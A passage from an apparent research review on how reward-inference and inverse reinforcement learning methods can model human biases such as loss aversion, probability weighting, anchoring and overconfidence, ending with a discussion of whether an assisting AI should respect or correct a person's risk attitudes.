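The two studies are compatible, because β determines how strongly apparent mistakes affect the learner's estimate of the reward. Suppose that, under the true reward function, a person picks an option worth one unit less than the alternative. The Boltzmann model gives this choice a probability of 27% if β is 1 but only 0.005% if β is 10. With β at 10, a few biased choices can lead the learner to assign the true reward function a very low probability. A fitted β falls when people often choose badly, which keeps the learner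 closer to its prior. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing β too low rather than too high. This plausibly explains the difference, but neither study compared a β of 10 with a fitted β on the same problems.

A fitted β still can't represent the direction of a person's bias. The person with the 1992 CPT parameters takes an 80% chance of 130 dollars over a sure 100 dollars only 21% of the time. A learner that calibrated β on these choices would set it to zero and learn nothing from her later ones.

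Ghosal and colleagues found similar limits in simulation. With extreme optimism or pessimism, no reward function made the Boltzmann model match the behaviour well. With extreme myopia, the model matched the behaviour closely, but so many reward functions fitted equally well that the learner couldn't identify the true one.

The study also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations and did not worsen what it inferred from the comparisons. This is useful evidence about clumsy demonstrations, but the study did not measure attitudes to risk.

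### When small errors become large

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour.

In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers low or high numbers depending on an unknown parameter. The learner assumes Boltzmann choice, sees her pick 1 and infers that she likes high numbers. In fact she likes low ones, but she greatly overvalues an extremely narrow range around 1. Because the range is so narrow, her overall choice probabilities hardly differ from the model's. The example requires her to overvalue exactly the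 number the learner happens to observe, so Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

They also prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence.

This holds if the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once a rising reward makes an action less attractive, raising the reward further must not make the action attractive again. The condition can fail even in simple problems, such as one three-by-three grid where moving up is the best action when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

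The bound can also be loose. For the person who takes the gamble 21% of the time, the Boltzmann model predicts 60% when given the true prize of 130 dollars. If the prize could be worth anywhere from 100 to 140 dollars, the bound allows an error of about 90 dollars. The risk-neutral learner estimates 108 dollars, so the actual error is 22 dollars.

In simulations with false beliefs, myopia and inexperienced demonstrators, the reward error fell steadily as the model of the demonstrator became more accurate. Hong and colleagues found the same with data from ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. They trained a policy to imitate the players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and mixed it with a near-optimal policy in varying proportions. The closer the learner's model was to the imitation policy, the better the learner inferred where the players were trying to land.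 But these experiments moved the model directly towards the correct one, whereas a researcher who adds loss aversion to a model of someone who misjudges gravity may not bring it any closer.

### Errors in probabilities and discounting

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors a learner can tolerate with unlimited data. A wrong β is then harmless, because it only rescales the rewards and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It still mattered for Ghosal and colleagues' learner, which had only five demonstrations. With any other error in the Boltzmann model, the learner is not guaranteed to rank all policies correctly. It can still find the best policy if the person's most frequent action in every state is the best one. Biases that only make the person less consistent therefore don't interfere with finding the best policy, but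 a risk attitude that makes her usually choose the worse option does.

Errors about probabilities or discounting are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error in either can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose an action brings a gain of 10,000 units if a fair coin lands heads and a loss of 10,000 if it lands tails. These amounts cancel out for a risk-neutral person who knows the odds, so they don't affect her behaviour. A learner that puts the chance of heads at 51% would value the gamble at 200 units. It therefore infers from her indifference that the gain is smaller or the loss larger than it really is. Larger amounts can make this discrepancy arbitrarily large, however small the error in the odds.

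This matters for models of risk because a learner that ignores probability weighting is in effect wrong about the odds a person acts on. But the theorem is about the worst case among all possible reward functions, and few people have huge rewards that cancel out exactly. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these failures, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

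Hong and colleagues' results look better partly because their experiments had only one unknown reward parameter, so large rewards could not cancel out. The papers also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance between reward functions because a reward of 0.001 is very close to a reward of −0.001, yet the two lead to opposite behaviour.

### Risk tolerance or inattention?

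A driver who speeds across an icy road may be willing to risk a skid, or she may not have noticed the ice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models the second possibility. Its simulated driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that leaves out some objects. She tends to choose a picture that leads to good driving and contains few objects, but each type of object has a separate weight that makes her more or less likely to include objects of that type. The learner is given the rewards and estimates these weights from her driving.

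In one test, the driver tended to ignore ice, on which the car had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The researchers fitted an ordinary IRL model to 100 of her journeys. They gave it the true rewards, let it add a bonus for driving on certain patches of ice, and fitted β, the discount factor and a rate of random actions. The driver simulated with the fitted model was still noisier than the original and sometimes missed the goal. The simulated driver also favoured one patch of ice, while the original crossed two about equally often. The extra parameters did not make up for the model's wrong explanation of why the original driver drove on ice.

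The attention model estimated the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but not the one for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias. A bias can therefore be hardest to measure in the situations where its consequences would be worst.

The study then simulated 215 drivers with different attention biases in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, which develops self-driving cars. Only the surrounding traffic followed the recordings. The method could reliably recover each driver's bias from 80 short drives, or about 12 minutes of driving. The study did not infer rewards and attention together, which a learner would have to do to distinguish inattention from a tolerance for skidding.

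### More parameters, less certainty

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing the wrong bias by not modelling bias at all. It assumes only an upper limit on how much reward each person's behaviour gives up, and the learner keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits. If a person who takes the sure 100 dollars gives up at most 5 dollars in expected reward, the other prize can be worth at most about 131 dollars. This range includes the true value of 130, but also every lower value. Other people's behaviour can narrow the range, but somebody has to set the limits without knowing the rewards, and a limit that is too low, such as 2 dollars in this example, would exclude the true value.

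At the other extreme, a learner could estimate the whole observation model from data. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shah and colleagues tried this and ran into significant practical difficulties. A formula such as CPT lies between these extremes but can still overfit, as the six-parameter model in the cup-stacking study may have.

The table covers the person who takes the gamble 21% of the time. It gives the value of the second prize that each model would infer from her choices if β is 0.1, and the typical random error after 100 choices. The last column shows how often each model then predicts she would choose a 10% chance of the same prize over a sure 15 dollars. The CPT models use the 1992 exponent.

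| Assumed model | Inferred prize (dollars) | Random error (dollars) | Predicted share choosing the 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 108 | 3 | 40% |
| CPT, γ = 0.70 | 115 | 7 | 50% |
| CPT, γ = 0.61 (correct) | 130 | 8 | 57% |
| CPT, γ = 0.50 | 163 | 10 | 66% |

The correct model has a larger random error than the risk-neutral one, because her choices respond less to the size of the prize when she underweights an 80% chance. After 100 choices, this increase is small compared with the 22-dollar error that the correct model removes. With only ten choices, the typical total error would be roughly 25 dollars under either model. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength can also be worse than assuming no bias, since setting γ to 0.50 gives an error of 33 dollars, compared with 22 for the risk-neutral model.

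A learner that also has to estimate γ needs answers to the question about the 10% chance, because all four models fit the original choices perfectly. The predictions in neighbouring rows differ by only 7 to 10 percentage points on that question, so the learner would need a few hundred answers to tell the models apart reliably.

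## Which biases are robust enough to encode, and with what parameters?

A learner should build in a bias only if people reliably have it and the learner can estimate its strength. A bad estimate can do more harm than leaving the bias out, as it did for the learner that set γ to 0.50. Before encoding a bias, a designer can check four things:

- Replication: new experiments find the effect again.
- Direction: the learner can predict which way the bias pushes a choice.
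- Transfer: the bias has a similar size with other stakes, other people or another way of asking.
- Stability: the same person shows it to a similar degree months later.

A learner that corrects one person's choices needs all four, but predicting the average choice of a large group doesn't require stability.

### The 1979 questions in 19 countries

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original argument rested on 13 contrasts between pairs of questions, such as the same final amounts described once as gains and once as losses. With all countries pooled, 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated. However, in 77% of the comparisons of a single question in a single country, the effect was smaller than the original.

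Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of people's pairs of choices, and expected utility for 44%. But expected utility allows two of the four possible patterns in each pair, and prospect theory allows those two and one more, so random answers would fit prospect theory 75% of the time. The better evidence for prospect theory is that 47% of pairs departed from expected utility in the direction it predicts, and only 9% in the opposite direction.

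The reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, replicated least well. Every contrast that failed to replicate in some country tested this effect, and one of them replicated in only 16% of countries. The pooled sample split almost evenly on both questions in that contrast, so there was no preference to reverse.

A pattern in a group need not appear in every member. The most common result was for a person to make choices that only prospect theory explains on five of 13 contrasts. An earlier study by Millroth and colleagues, in which most participants had low numeracy, looked at nine such patterns and found that people most often showed two.

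### How strong is loss aversion?

The 19-country study did not test loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates of λ from 150 papers and finds a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The famous 1992 estimate of 2.25 is above that range. Brown and colleagues' 2021 working paper reports that 94% of the raw estimates were above 1, which supports the usual finding that losses weigh more than gains.

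That narrow range describes the average of all studies, but a designer needs to know what λ will be in a new setting. Brown and colleagues fitted a skewed (log-normal) distribution to the differences between papers, with a standard deviation of 0.74. Under that distribution, the λ from a new paper has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.9 and 3.8. The study features that Brown and colleagues recorded explained only 14% of the variation.

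Estimates of λ also depend on whether researchers report the mean or the median. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both for individual people's λ, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people with very high values pull up the mean. Walasek and colleagues had earlier refitted a single CPT model to 19 sets of raw data and got an average of only 1.31. If we ignore curvature and probability weighting, someone with λ = 1.31 accepts an even chance of losing 100 dollars once the possible gain exceeds 131 dollars, while someone with λ = 2.25 needs a possible gain of more than 225 dollars.

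Most of these figures come from students and other volunteers. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues offered a representative sample of 1,000 American adults an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Sixty per cent accepted, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. The adults were not keen on gambling in general, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. Chapman and colleagues estimated each person's λ from 20 questions and found that 57% of the adults were "loss tolerant", with λ below 1. The share was 47% and 55% in two other measurements of representative samples.

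The participants gambled with points that the researchers had given them, which might have made losses feel unreal. Chapman and colleagues tested a model of this effect, and it fitted the choices very badly. Most of the students were loss averse even though they also gambled with points they had just received. Many earlier experiments could hardly have detected loss tolerance, because they offered few or no gambles with a negative expected value. Setting λ = 2.25 in reward inference would treat about half of American adults as loss averse when they are loss tolerant, at least with stakes of a few dollars.

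### Is λ a property of the person or of the menu?

Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, changed the range of gains and losses that people saw during an experiment. They propose that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen recently. If losses run up to 20 dollars and gains up to 40, a loss of 15 is among the largest losses while a gain of 15 is unremarkable, so people turn down an even chance of either. If the ranges are swapped, the same people should look loss tolerant.

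In *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, André and de Langhe objected that each condition used different gambles to estimate λ, which could produce the difference by itself. A reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, maintains that the range does change which gambles people accept, and adds that λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion. Other experimenters have since weakened loss aversion by changing the distribution of amounts, but could not reverse it. Whether the range changes people's attitudes or only the estimate of λ, a λ fitted to one set of gambles may mispredict choices from another.

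Gal and Rucker (2017) argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that scientists have kept believing in loss aversion despite evidence against it. In Scientific American's *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, Gal denies that people generally avoid losses more vigorously than they pursue gains. He points out that price rises do not affect consumers more than price cuts, and that warnings about losses persuade people no better than promises of gains.

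Gal and Rucker attribute many apparent cases of loss aversion to a preference for the status quo. Turning down a gamble usually means doing nothing, so refusals alone cannot separate the two explanations. Choices where doing nothing leads to a loss can. For example, a loss-averse investor would sell a fund that is certain to fall, while one who prefers not to change anything would keep it.

*Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva et al., 2020) defends the effect but argues that its strength depends on the circumstances. FORRT's online record of replications lists one attempt to repeat this work. Zeif and Yechiam obtained the same results with the original method. But when they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, in five further studies with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small amounts. The evidence for a universal λ is therefore much weaker than the evidence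 that some people, in some settings, give losses extra weight.

### Probability weighting and the order of outcomes

The tendency to respond too weakly to differences in probability is more dependable. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combines 812 estimates of curvature and probability weighting from 166 papers and about 52,000 people, and gives a 99.2% chance that a future study would find this insensitivity. Its size is much harder to predict. The study features recorded in the meta-analysis together explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity, and the most important of them was the method of measurement. For example, when people choose from lists in which the probabilities change from row to row, a fair share of the estimates indicate that they react too strongly to probability.

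CPT also claims that in gambles with three or more outcomes, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank. *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020) tests this directly. Suppose a gamble pays X with 40% probability, Y with 30% and Z with 30%, where X is the largest amount and Z the smallest. The experimenter raises Y slightly and asks how much of Z the person would give up in return. She then lowers X to between Y and Z and asks again.

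Lowering X below Y makes Y the best outcome instead of the middle one. With the 1992 weighting function and linear utility, this raises the decision weight on Y from 0.16 to 0.32 and leaves the weight on Z at 0.47. The person should therefore give up 35 cents in Z for an extra dollar in Y when X is the best outcome, and 68 cents when Y is. Bernheim and Sprenger found no such jump in the amount people would give up.

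CPT could explain that result with a nearly linear weighting function, but other answers in the experiment showed that relative weights changed strongly with the probabilities, which requires a strongly curved function (Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger, 2022, *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*). Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike complex gambles, meaning those with many different outcomes.

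Wakker, in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, replies that the experiment captured well-known shortcuts instead of genuine preferences, and that its method cannot separate probability weighting from utility. The first objection matters less for an observation model, which has to describe how people choose even when they use shortcuts. He also notes that earlier studies had found many violations of rank dependence, which is a reason to be cautious about encoding it.

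Published parameters give little guidance for choices with more than two outcomes, because over 80% of the tasks in Imai and colleagues' collection had only two. A designer who applies them to a driver facing a dozen possible manoeuvres relies on the least supported part of CPT.

### Risk or complexity?

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether these patterns have anything to do with risk. Participants valued ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. This mirror pays exactly $2.50, so neither risk attitudes nor distorted probabilities can explain valuing it at any other amount. Yet participants overvalued and undervalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries. Patterns like loss aversion appeared even though nobody could lose anything, and people who made these errors with mirrors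 tended to show the same patterns with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. These participants were 5 to 10 times as likely as people in previous studies to choose options that were worse in every respect. The critics report on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that the median person in the other quarter priced mirrors at their expected value but lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

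Oprea replied that his findings still hold in that quarter when measured by the mean, and that the median summarizes such data poorly. The two sides disagree partly about whether a minority of large errors should count. The critics' result shows that risk itself matters for careful participants. But a learner must also handle people who misunderstand their options, and Oprea's data suggest that these people may appear to have prospect-theory preferences when they are only confused.

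The two accounts also differ on whether a person's weighting function should change with the display. It should stay the same if it describes a preference, but become closer to linear with a clearer display if it comes from difficulty. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Oprea and Vieider in which people saw samples drawn from lotteries whose odds they already knew. The samples added no information, but the insensitivity to probability disappeared.

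### Odds that people learn by experience

People act as if they give rare events too much weight when they are told the odds, and too little when they learn the odds from experience, as a driver learns how likely the car ahead is to brake. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered people either 3 points for certain or a 10% chance of 32 points. When people were told the odds, 48% took the gamble, but only 20% did when they learned the odds by pressing buttons and watching the results.

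Much of this gap comes from small samples. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32 points. She may weigh what she saw correctly and still ignore the prize. A meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) found that small samples were the largest cause, but that the gap remained after the researchers removed nearly all sampling error. According to Imai and colleagues, many studies of experienced odds find a weighting function that lowers small probabilities and raises large ones. Kar and colleagues fitted the same shape to players in their poaching game.

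Imai and colleagues left such studies out of their averages, and the 1992 parameters also come from stated odds, so using either for drivers, cyclists or robot partners could get the direction of the bias wrong. The error depends on what each person happens to have seen, so reversing the weighting function for everyone would not fix it. For example, someone who tried the gamble seven times and saw one prize would put its probability at about 14%, which is too high. A learner does better to model the person's experience. If it has a record of her earlier trips, it can use the frequency of sudden stops on them as her belief. If it has no record, it can average over the samples she might have seen.

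### Anchoring

Anchoring replicates very reliably when people have just considered a number. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tried to replicate 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Four of the tests involved anchoring on quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, and all four succeeded, with larger effects than in the original study.

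The evidence is weaker for an effect of numbers that people merely happen to see. Many Labs 2 (2018), a later project led by Klein, repeated an experiment in which people predicted the sales of a smartphone called either P17 or P97, and found that the number had almost no effect. Arbitrary numbers also seem to affect valuations less than guesses about facts. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated a well-known study in which an arbitrary number changed how much money people demanded for listening to an unpleasant sound, and found a much weaker effect.

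The strength of anchoring varies widely. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, each extra point on the wheel raised the median estimate by about 0.36 points. Among the reliable workers in Mathur and colleagues' study, each extra point in one rating raised the next by only 0.03, and in some labelling tasks the effect reversed. A designer should therefore model anchoring as a property of the particular display and measure it there, for example by showing randomly chosen annotators a different starting score.

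### Three kinds of overconfidence

A model needs to treat Moore and Healy's three forms of overconfidence separately because the same task can increase one and decrease another. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but think they are worse than others. Both tendencies reverse on easy tasks.

Moore and Healy explain this without appealing to vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's, so their estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially their estimates of others. Suppose a person expects everyone to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but the quiz is hard and everyone gets 2. She notices her own trouble and guesses 3 for herself and 4 for the others, so she overestimates her score but wrongly ranks herself below them. If the quiz is easy and everyone gets 8, she might guess 7 for herself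 and 6 for the others, underestimating her score and wrongly ranking herself above them.

A single "overconfidence" parameter that raises a driver's perceived chance of success would therefore have the wrong sign for easy manoeuvres. A learner could instead model the driver's estimate as lying between the true chance and the chance she expected beforehand. It would then need information about how hard the manoeuvre is and what she is used to.

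The third form, being too sure of one's beliefs (overprecision), has a more consistent direction. Moore and Healy report that the ranges people give as 90% certain usually contain the right answer less than half the time. If a person's errors follow a normal distribution and her 90% ranges contain the right answer 50% of the time, she acts as if the standard deviation were 41% of its true value. For an investor this overprecise about returns, the mean-variance formula would underestimate risk aversion by a factor of about six.

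That factor is an illustration, not a value to build in, because the size of the error depends on the question. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people gave better ranges when they judged the two ends separately. An adviser can measure a client's overprecision by asking her for ranges and checking them against later results, but those ranges may not match the beliefs behind her portfolio.

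### How stable is one person's attitude to risk?

Chapman and colleagues measured one representative sample twice, about six months apart. The two estimates of the loss-aversion parameter λ had a correlation of 0.38, close to the 0.41 for risk aversion. More traditional measures of risk aversion had correlations of 0.26 to 0.33. Of the people with λ below 1 the first time, 71% were below 1 again, compared with about half expected by chance.

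A correlation of 0.38 means that people whose first estimate is one standard deviation above average will, on average, be only 0.38 standard deviations above it six months later. Some of this change must be measurement error, since each estimate used only ten questions, but we can't tell from the correlation alone how much is real change in people. Whatever the cause, a learner that stores last year's λ should move it a good part of the way back towards the average.

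Measures of risk-taking also disagree when taken on the same day. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 such measures. Some were self-reports, in which people described their willingness to take risks or reported risky activities, and others were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The self-reports agreed fairly well with each other, but the tasks agreed poorly with the self-reports and with one another. The self-reports were also more stable than the tasks when 109 people returned after six months.

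Self-reports rank people more consistently than tasks do, which is awkward for reward inference because parameters such as λ and γ come from the tasks. Self-reports give no number to put in a value function, and Suresh and colleagues' questionnaire did not predict people's choice of route. Lottery tasks still have some value. In Chapman and colleagues' sample, people with a low λ gambled more and held more of their assets in stocks, although measured risk aversion was generally unrelated to such behaviour.

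### Published averages, shared priors or individual fitting

The simplest option is to copy published values. The choice of publication then matters, as a comparison between the 1992 medians and Imai and colleagues' averages shows. Those averages correspond to an exponent of 0.67 for gains, instead of 0.88, and a weighting function

w(p) = 0.98 · p^0.68 / (0.98 · p^0.68 + (1 − p)^0.68).

| Gamble | Expected value | Worth with the 1992 medians | Worth with the 2025 averages |
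|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 100 dollars | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 50% chance of 100 dollars | 50 | 37 | 35 |
| 80% chance of 130 dollars | 104 | 74 | 79 |

The two parameter sets give nearly the same prediction for the 50% chance but differ on the 10% chance. A person with the 1992 medians would buy the 10% chance for its expected value, and a person with the newer averages would not. Both sets predict the choice of a sure 100 dollars over an 80% chance of 130. With the 1992 medians, that prediction depends on probability weighting, while with the newer averages the curvature of the value function would be enough on its own.

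The newer figures are based on far more data, but averaging each parameter separately across studies may give a combination that fits nobody, because the curvature and weighting estimates within a study compensate for each other. A designer who copies values should take the whole set from one study whose people and task resemble the application, and use that study's formula.

A hierarchical prior is usually a better starting point. The learner assumes that each person's parameters come from a shared distribution, then updates its estimates using that person's choices. The shared distribution must reflect the variation between people, which is much larger than the variation between papers that Brown and colleagues' distribution describes. In Chapman and colleagues' representative sample, a third of people had a λ below 0.57 and a third had one above 1.23. A log-normal distribution with those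 cut-offs has a median of 0.84 and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.89, compared with 0.37 between papers.

Suppose a person's choices suggest that λ is 2.25, with an error as large as the spread between people. The learner should then estimate about 1.4, halfway on the logarithmic scale between 2.25 and 0.84, the centre of the population distribution. With four times as many choices, the error would halve and the estimate should rise to about 1.85. Both estimates should be somewhat closer to 0.84, because some of the measured spread is itself error and the true distribution is narrower. For students, the distribution should be centred on a higher λ.

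Individual fitting needs the most data but does not have to take long. Chapman and colleagues' method always asks the most informative question given the earlier answers, and 20 questions were enough to estimate a λ that predicted gambling. Such a test suits an investor who will later face stated odds and amounts of money. Estimates from different tasks agree poorly, which is a reason to fit a driver's parameters to driving itself and use the prior until there is enough driving data.

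The evidence for each bias falls short in different places.

| Bias | Replicates | Predictable direction | Similar size across settings | Stable within a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion for even chances of a gain | yes | yes | no, depends on the method | moderately (correlation of 0.41) |
| Risk seeking for losses | partly | weakly | no | unclear |
| Reference dependence | yes, in all 19 countries | only if the reference point is known | unclear | unclear |
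| Loss aversion | yes among students, mixed elsewhere | no, about half of US adults lean the other way | no, depends on people and stakes | moderately (correlation of 0.38) |
| Probability weighting, stated odds | yes | yes with two outcomes, disputed with more | no, depends on the method | unclear |
| Probability weighting, experienced odds | yes | often the reverse of stated odds | no, depends on what the person has seen | unclear |
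| Anchoring on a number just considered | yes | usually towards the number | no, from 0.36 per point to 0.03 | unclear |
| Overestimating or overplacing oneself | yes | only if the difficulty is known | no | unclear |
| Overprecision | yes | yes | no, depends on the question | unclear |

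## Should an assisting AI respect or correct a person's attitudes to risk and loss?

An assistant that has accurately estimated someone's loss aversion must still decide whether to act on it. Suppose a person with a λ of 2.25 refuses a coin bet that wins 200 dollars on heads and loses 100 on tails, because its value to her is −12.5 (leaving out curvature and probability weighting). She would still accept a package of a hundred such bets, which has an average gain of 5,000 dollars and a less than 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money.

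Now suppose the bets reach her assistant one at a time. If it refuses each one, as she would, she misses an almost certain gain she wants, but if it accepts them all, it makes a hundred bets she would have refused. The assistant needs λ to interpret her refusals in either case, but it could then treat λ as part of what she wants or as a mistake to correct.

### Samuelson's argument

The economist Paul Samuelson offered this bet to some colleagues at lunch, as he recounts in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets.

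Samuelson proved that nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences if they would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 bets the colleague would refuse the last one, whatever the earlier results, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The proof does not settle which preference is wrong. Samuelson objected to accepting the package of a hundred bets, which could lose 10,000 dollars, because an expected-utility maximiser has to count that loss however unlikely it is. According to Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* (2018), Benartzi and Thaler instead concluded that refusing the single bet is irrational, while Lopes and Rabin saw the result as a reason to reject expected utility theory. An assistant committed to expected utility could therefore accept every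 bet or refuse all hundred, depending on which of the person's preferences it treated as correct.

Stefánsson argues that both preferences can be rational, because the proof relies on the principle of event-wise dominance. Under this principle, if the possibilities are divided into events in any way, and a person prefers one option to another given each event, she must prefer it overall. Here, the events are the possible results of the first 99 bets, and given any of them she would rather not add another bet.

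But none of these events determines how the last coin lands, and the extra bet wins half the time. If the events also specify the last coin, she no longer prefers the smaller package in all of them. Someone who cares about the overall spread of results can also reasonably mind a 100-dollar loss less when 99 other bets are likely to cover it. Anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational therefore has a reason to reject the principle. This defends the person against the charge of inconsistency, but Stefánsson notes that a full defence would also have to justify looking at the bets one by one.

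### Removing the distortions

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) would keep a person's utilities but remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion. They use prospect theory to interpret the person's answers and expected utility to give advice.

Take the traveller who found arriving late as good as a 71% chance of being on time and a 29% chance of missing the meeting. On a scale from 0 (missing it) to 1 (on time), a conventional analysis gives late arrival a utility of 0.71. But if she follows the 1992 weighting function, a 71% chance has a decision weight of only 0.54, so the corrected utility is 0.54. An assistant using this figure would prefer a route with a 60% chance of arriving on time to one that is certain to be late. The traveller would choose the late route, because a 60% chance has a decision weight of only 0.47.

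One argument for the assistant's approach is that it used the true odds to pursue the outcomes she said she wanted. The correction also made answers like hers more consistent. Two standard methods of measuring utility, one asking for a probability and the other for a sure amount, normally give different results for the same person, but the correction removed the discrepancy in an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues.

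That agreement is evidence that prospect theory describes the answers well, but not that weighting is a mistake, because a correct theory of someone's tastes would also make her answers agree. The correction can also go wrong when an assistant applies average parameters to everyone, since around half of the American adults in Chapman and colleagues' samples were not loss averse. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend corrected utilities when an adviser cannot correct the biases in interactive sessions, so an assistant that can talk to the traveller has less justification for correcting her answers without telling her.

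### A rational dislike of risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that rational people must weight outcomes by their probabilities alone. In her risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory, two people can want the same things equally, agree on the odds and still reasonably differ in how much they care about the worse outcomes. The theory orders a gamble's outcomes from the worst, o₁, to the best, oₙ, and values the gamble at

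REU = u(o₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) · [u(oᵢ) − u(oᵢ₋₁)], with the sum running from i = 2 to n.

Here pᵢ is the probability of getting at least oᵢ, and r is the person's risk function. Buchak starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(pᵢ). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. For gains, the formula works like CPT's, with r in place of the weighting function w, but she offers it as an account of rational choice.

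*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma, 2019) gives Samuelson's colleague linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p². The single bet is then worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 dollars to him, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth −12.5 dollars and three are worth about 9, so he would refuse a package of two and accept a package of three. This fits Samuelson's report that the real colleague would have refused two. A hundred bets are worth about 4,155 dollars to him by exact calculation, a little more than the 4,005 that Thoma gives. On these assumptions, a gamble is worth the average of the worse of two independent plays, and with a hundred bets even the worse play is usually a large gain.

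Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) also allows the choices that the economist Maurice Allais used against expected utility theory in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices are about whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, with the other 89% unchanged, so expected utility theory requires the same answer each time. With r(p) = p² and a square-root utility function, REU permits both common preferences, because reducing the chance of winning from 100% to 99% lowers a gamble's value more than reducing it from 11% to 10%.

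This defence covers much less than CPT describes. REU has no reference point, so it cannot justify changing a choice when the final amounts stay the same and only their description changes from gains to losses. With linear utility and r(p) = p², REU values a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 25 cents, while Tversky and Kahneman's students valued it at 14 dollars. An assistant that follows Buchak could respect a person's general caution about bad outcomes without respecting every effect of wording.

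### Caution over a lifetime

Buchak's theory runs into difficulty because life contains many gambles. The person may never be offered a hundred coin bets as a package, but she regularly chooses insurance, routes to work and places to eat.

Thoma considers two ways of handling such a series. A resolute person picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, so she accepts all hundred bets. For small, repeated bets, she behaves almost exactly like someone with no special dislike of risk, because the REU per bet approaches the bet's expected utility as the number of bets grows. A sophisticated person predicts her later choices and reasons back from them. She knows she will refuse the last bet, so she also refuses the one before it, and so on back to the first. She would pay up to 4,155 dollars at the start for someone to make her accept them all.

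Buchak could allow people to be neither strictly resolute nor strictly sophisticated, or to consider as many or as few bets together as they like. Thoma replies that almost any series of choices would then fit the same risk function r, which would no longer describe a steady trait or give much guidance. This is a serious problem for an assistant that infers r from isolated choices and applies it to a month of decisions.

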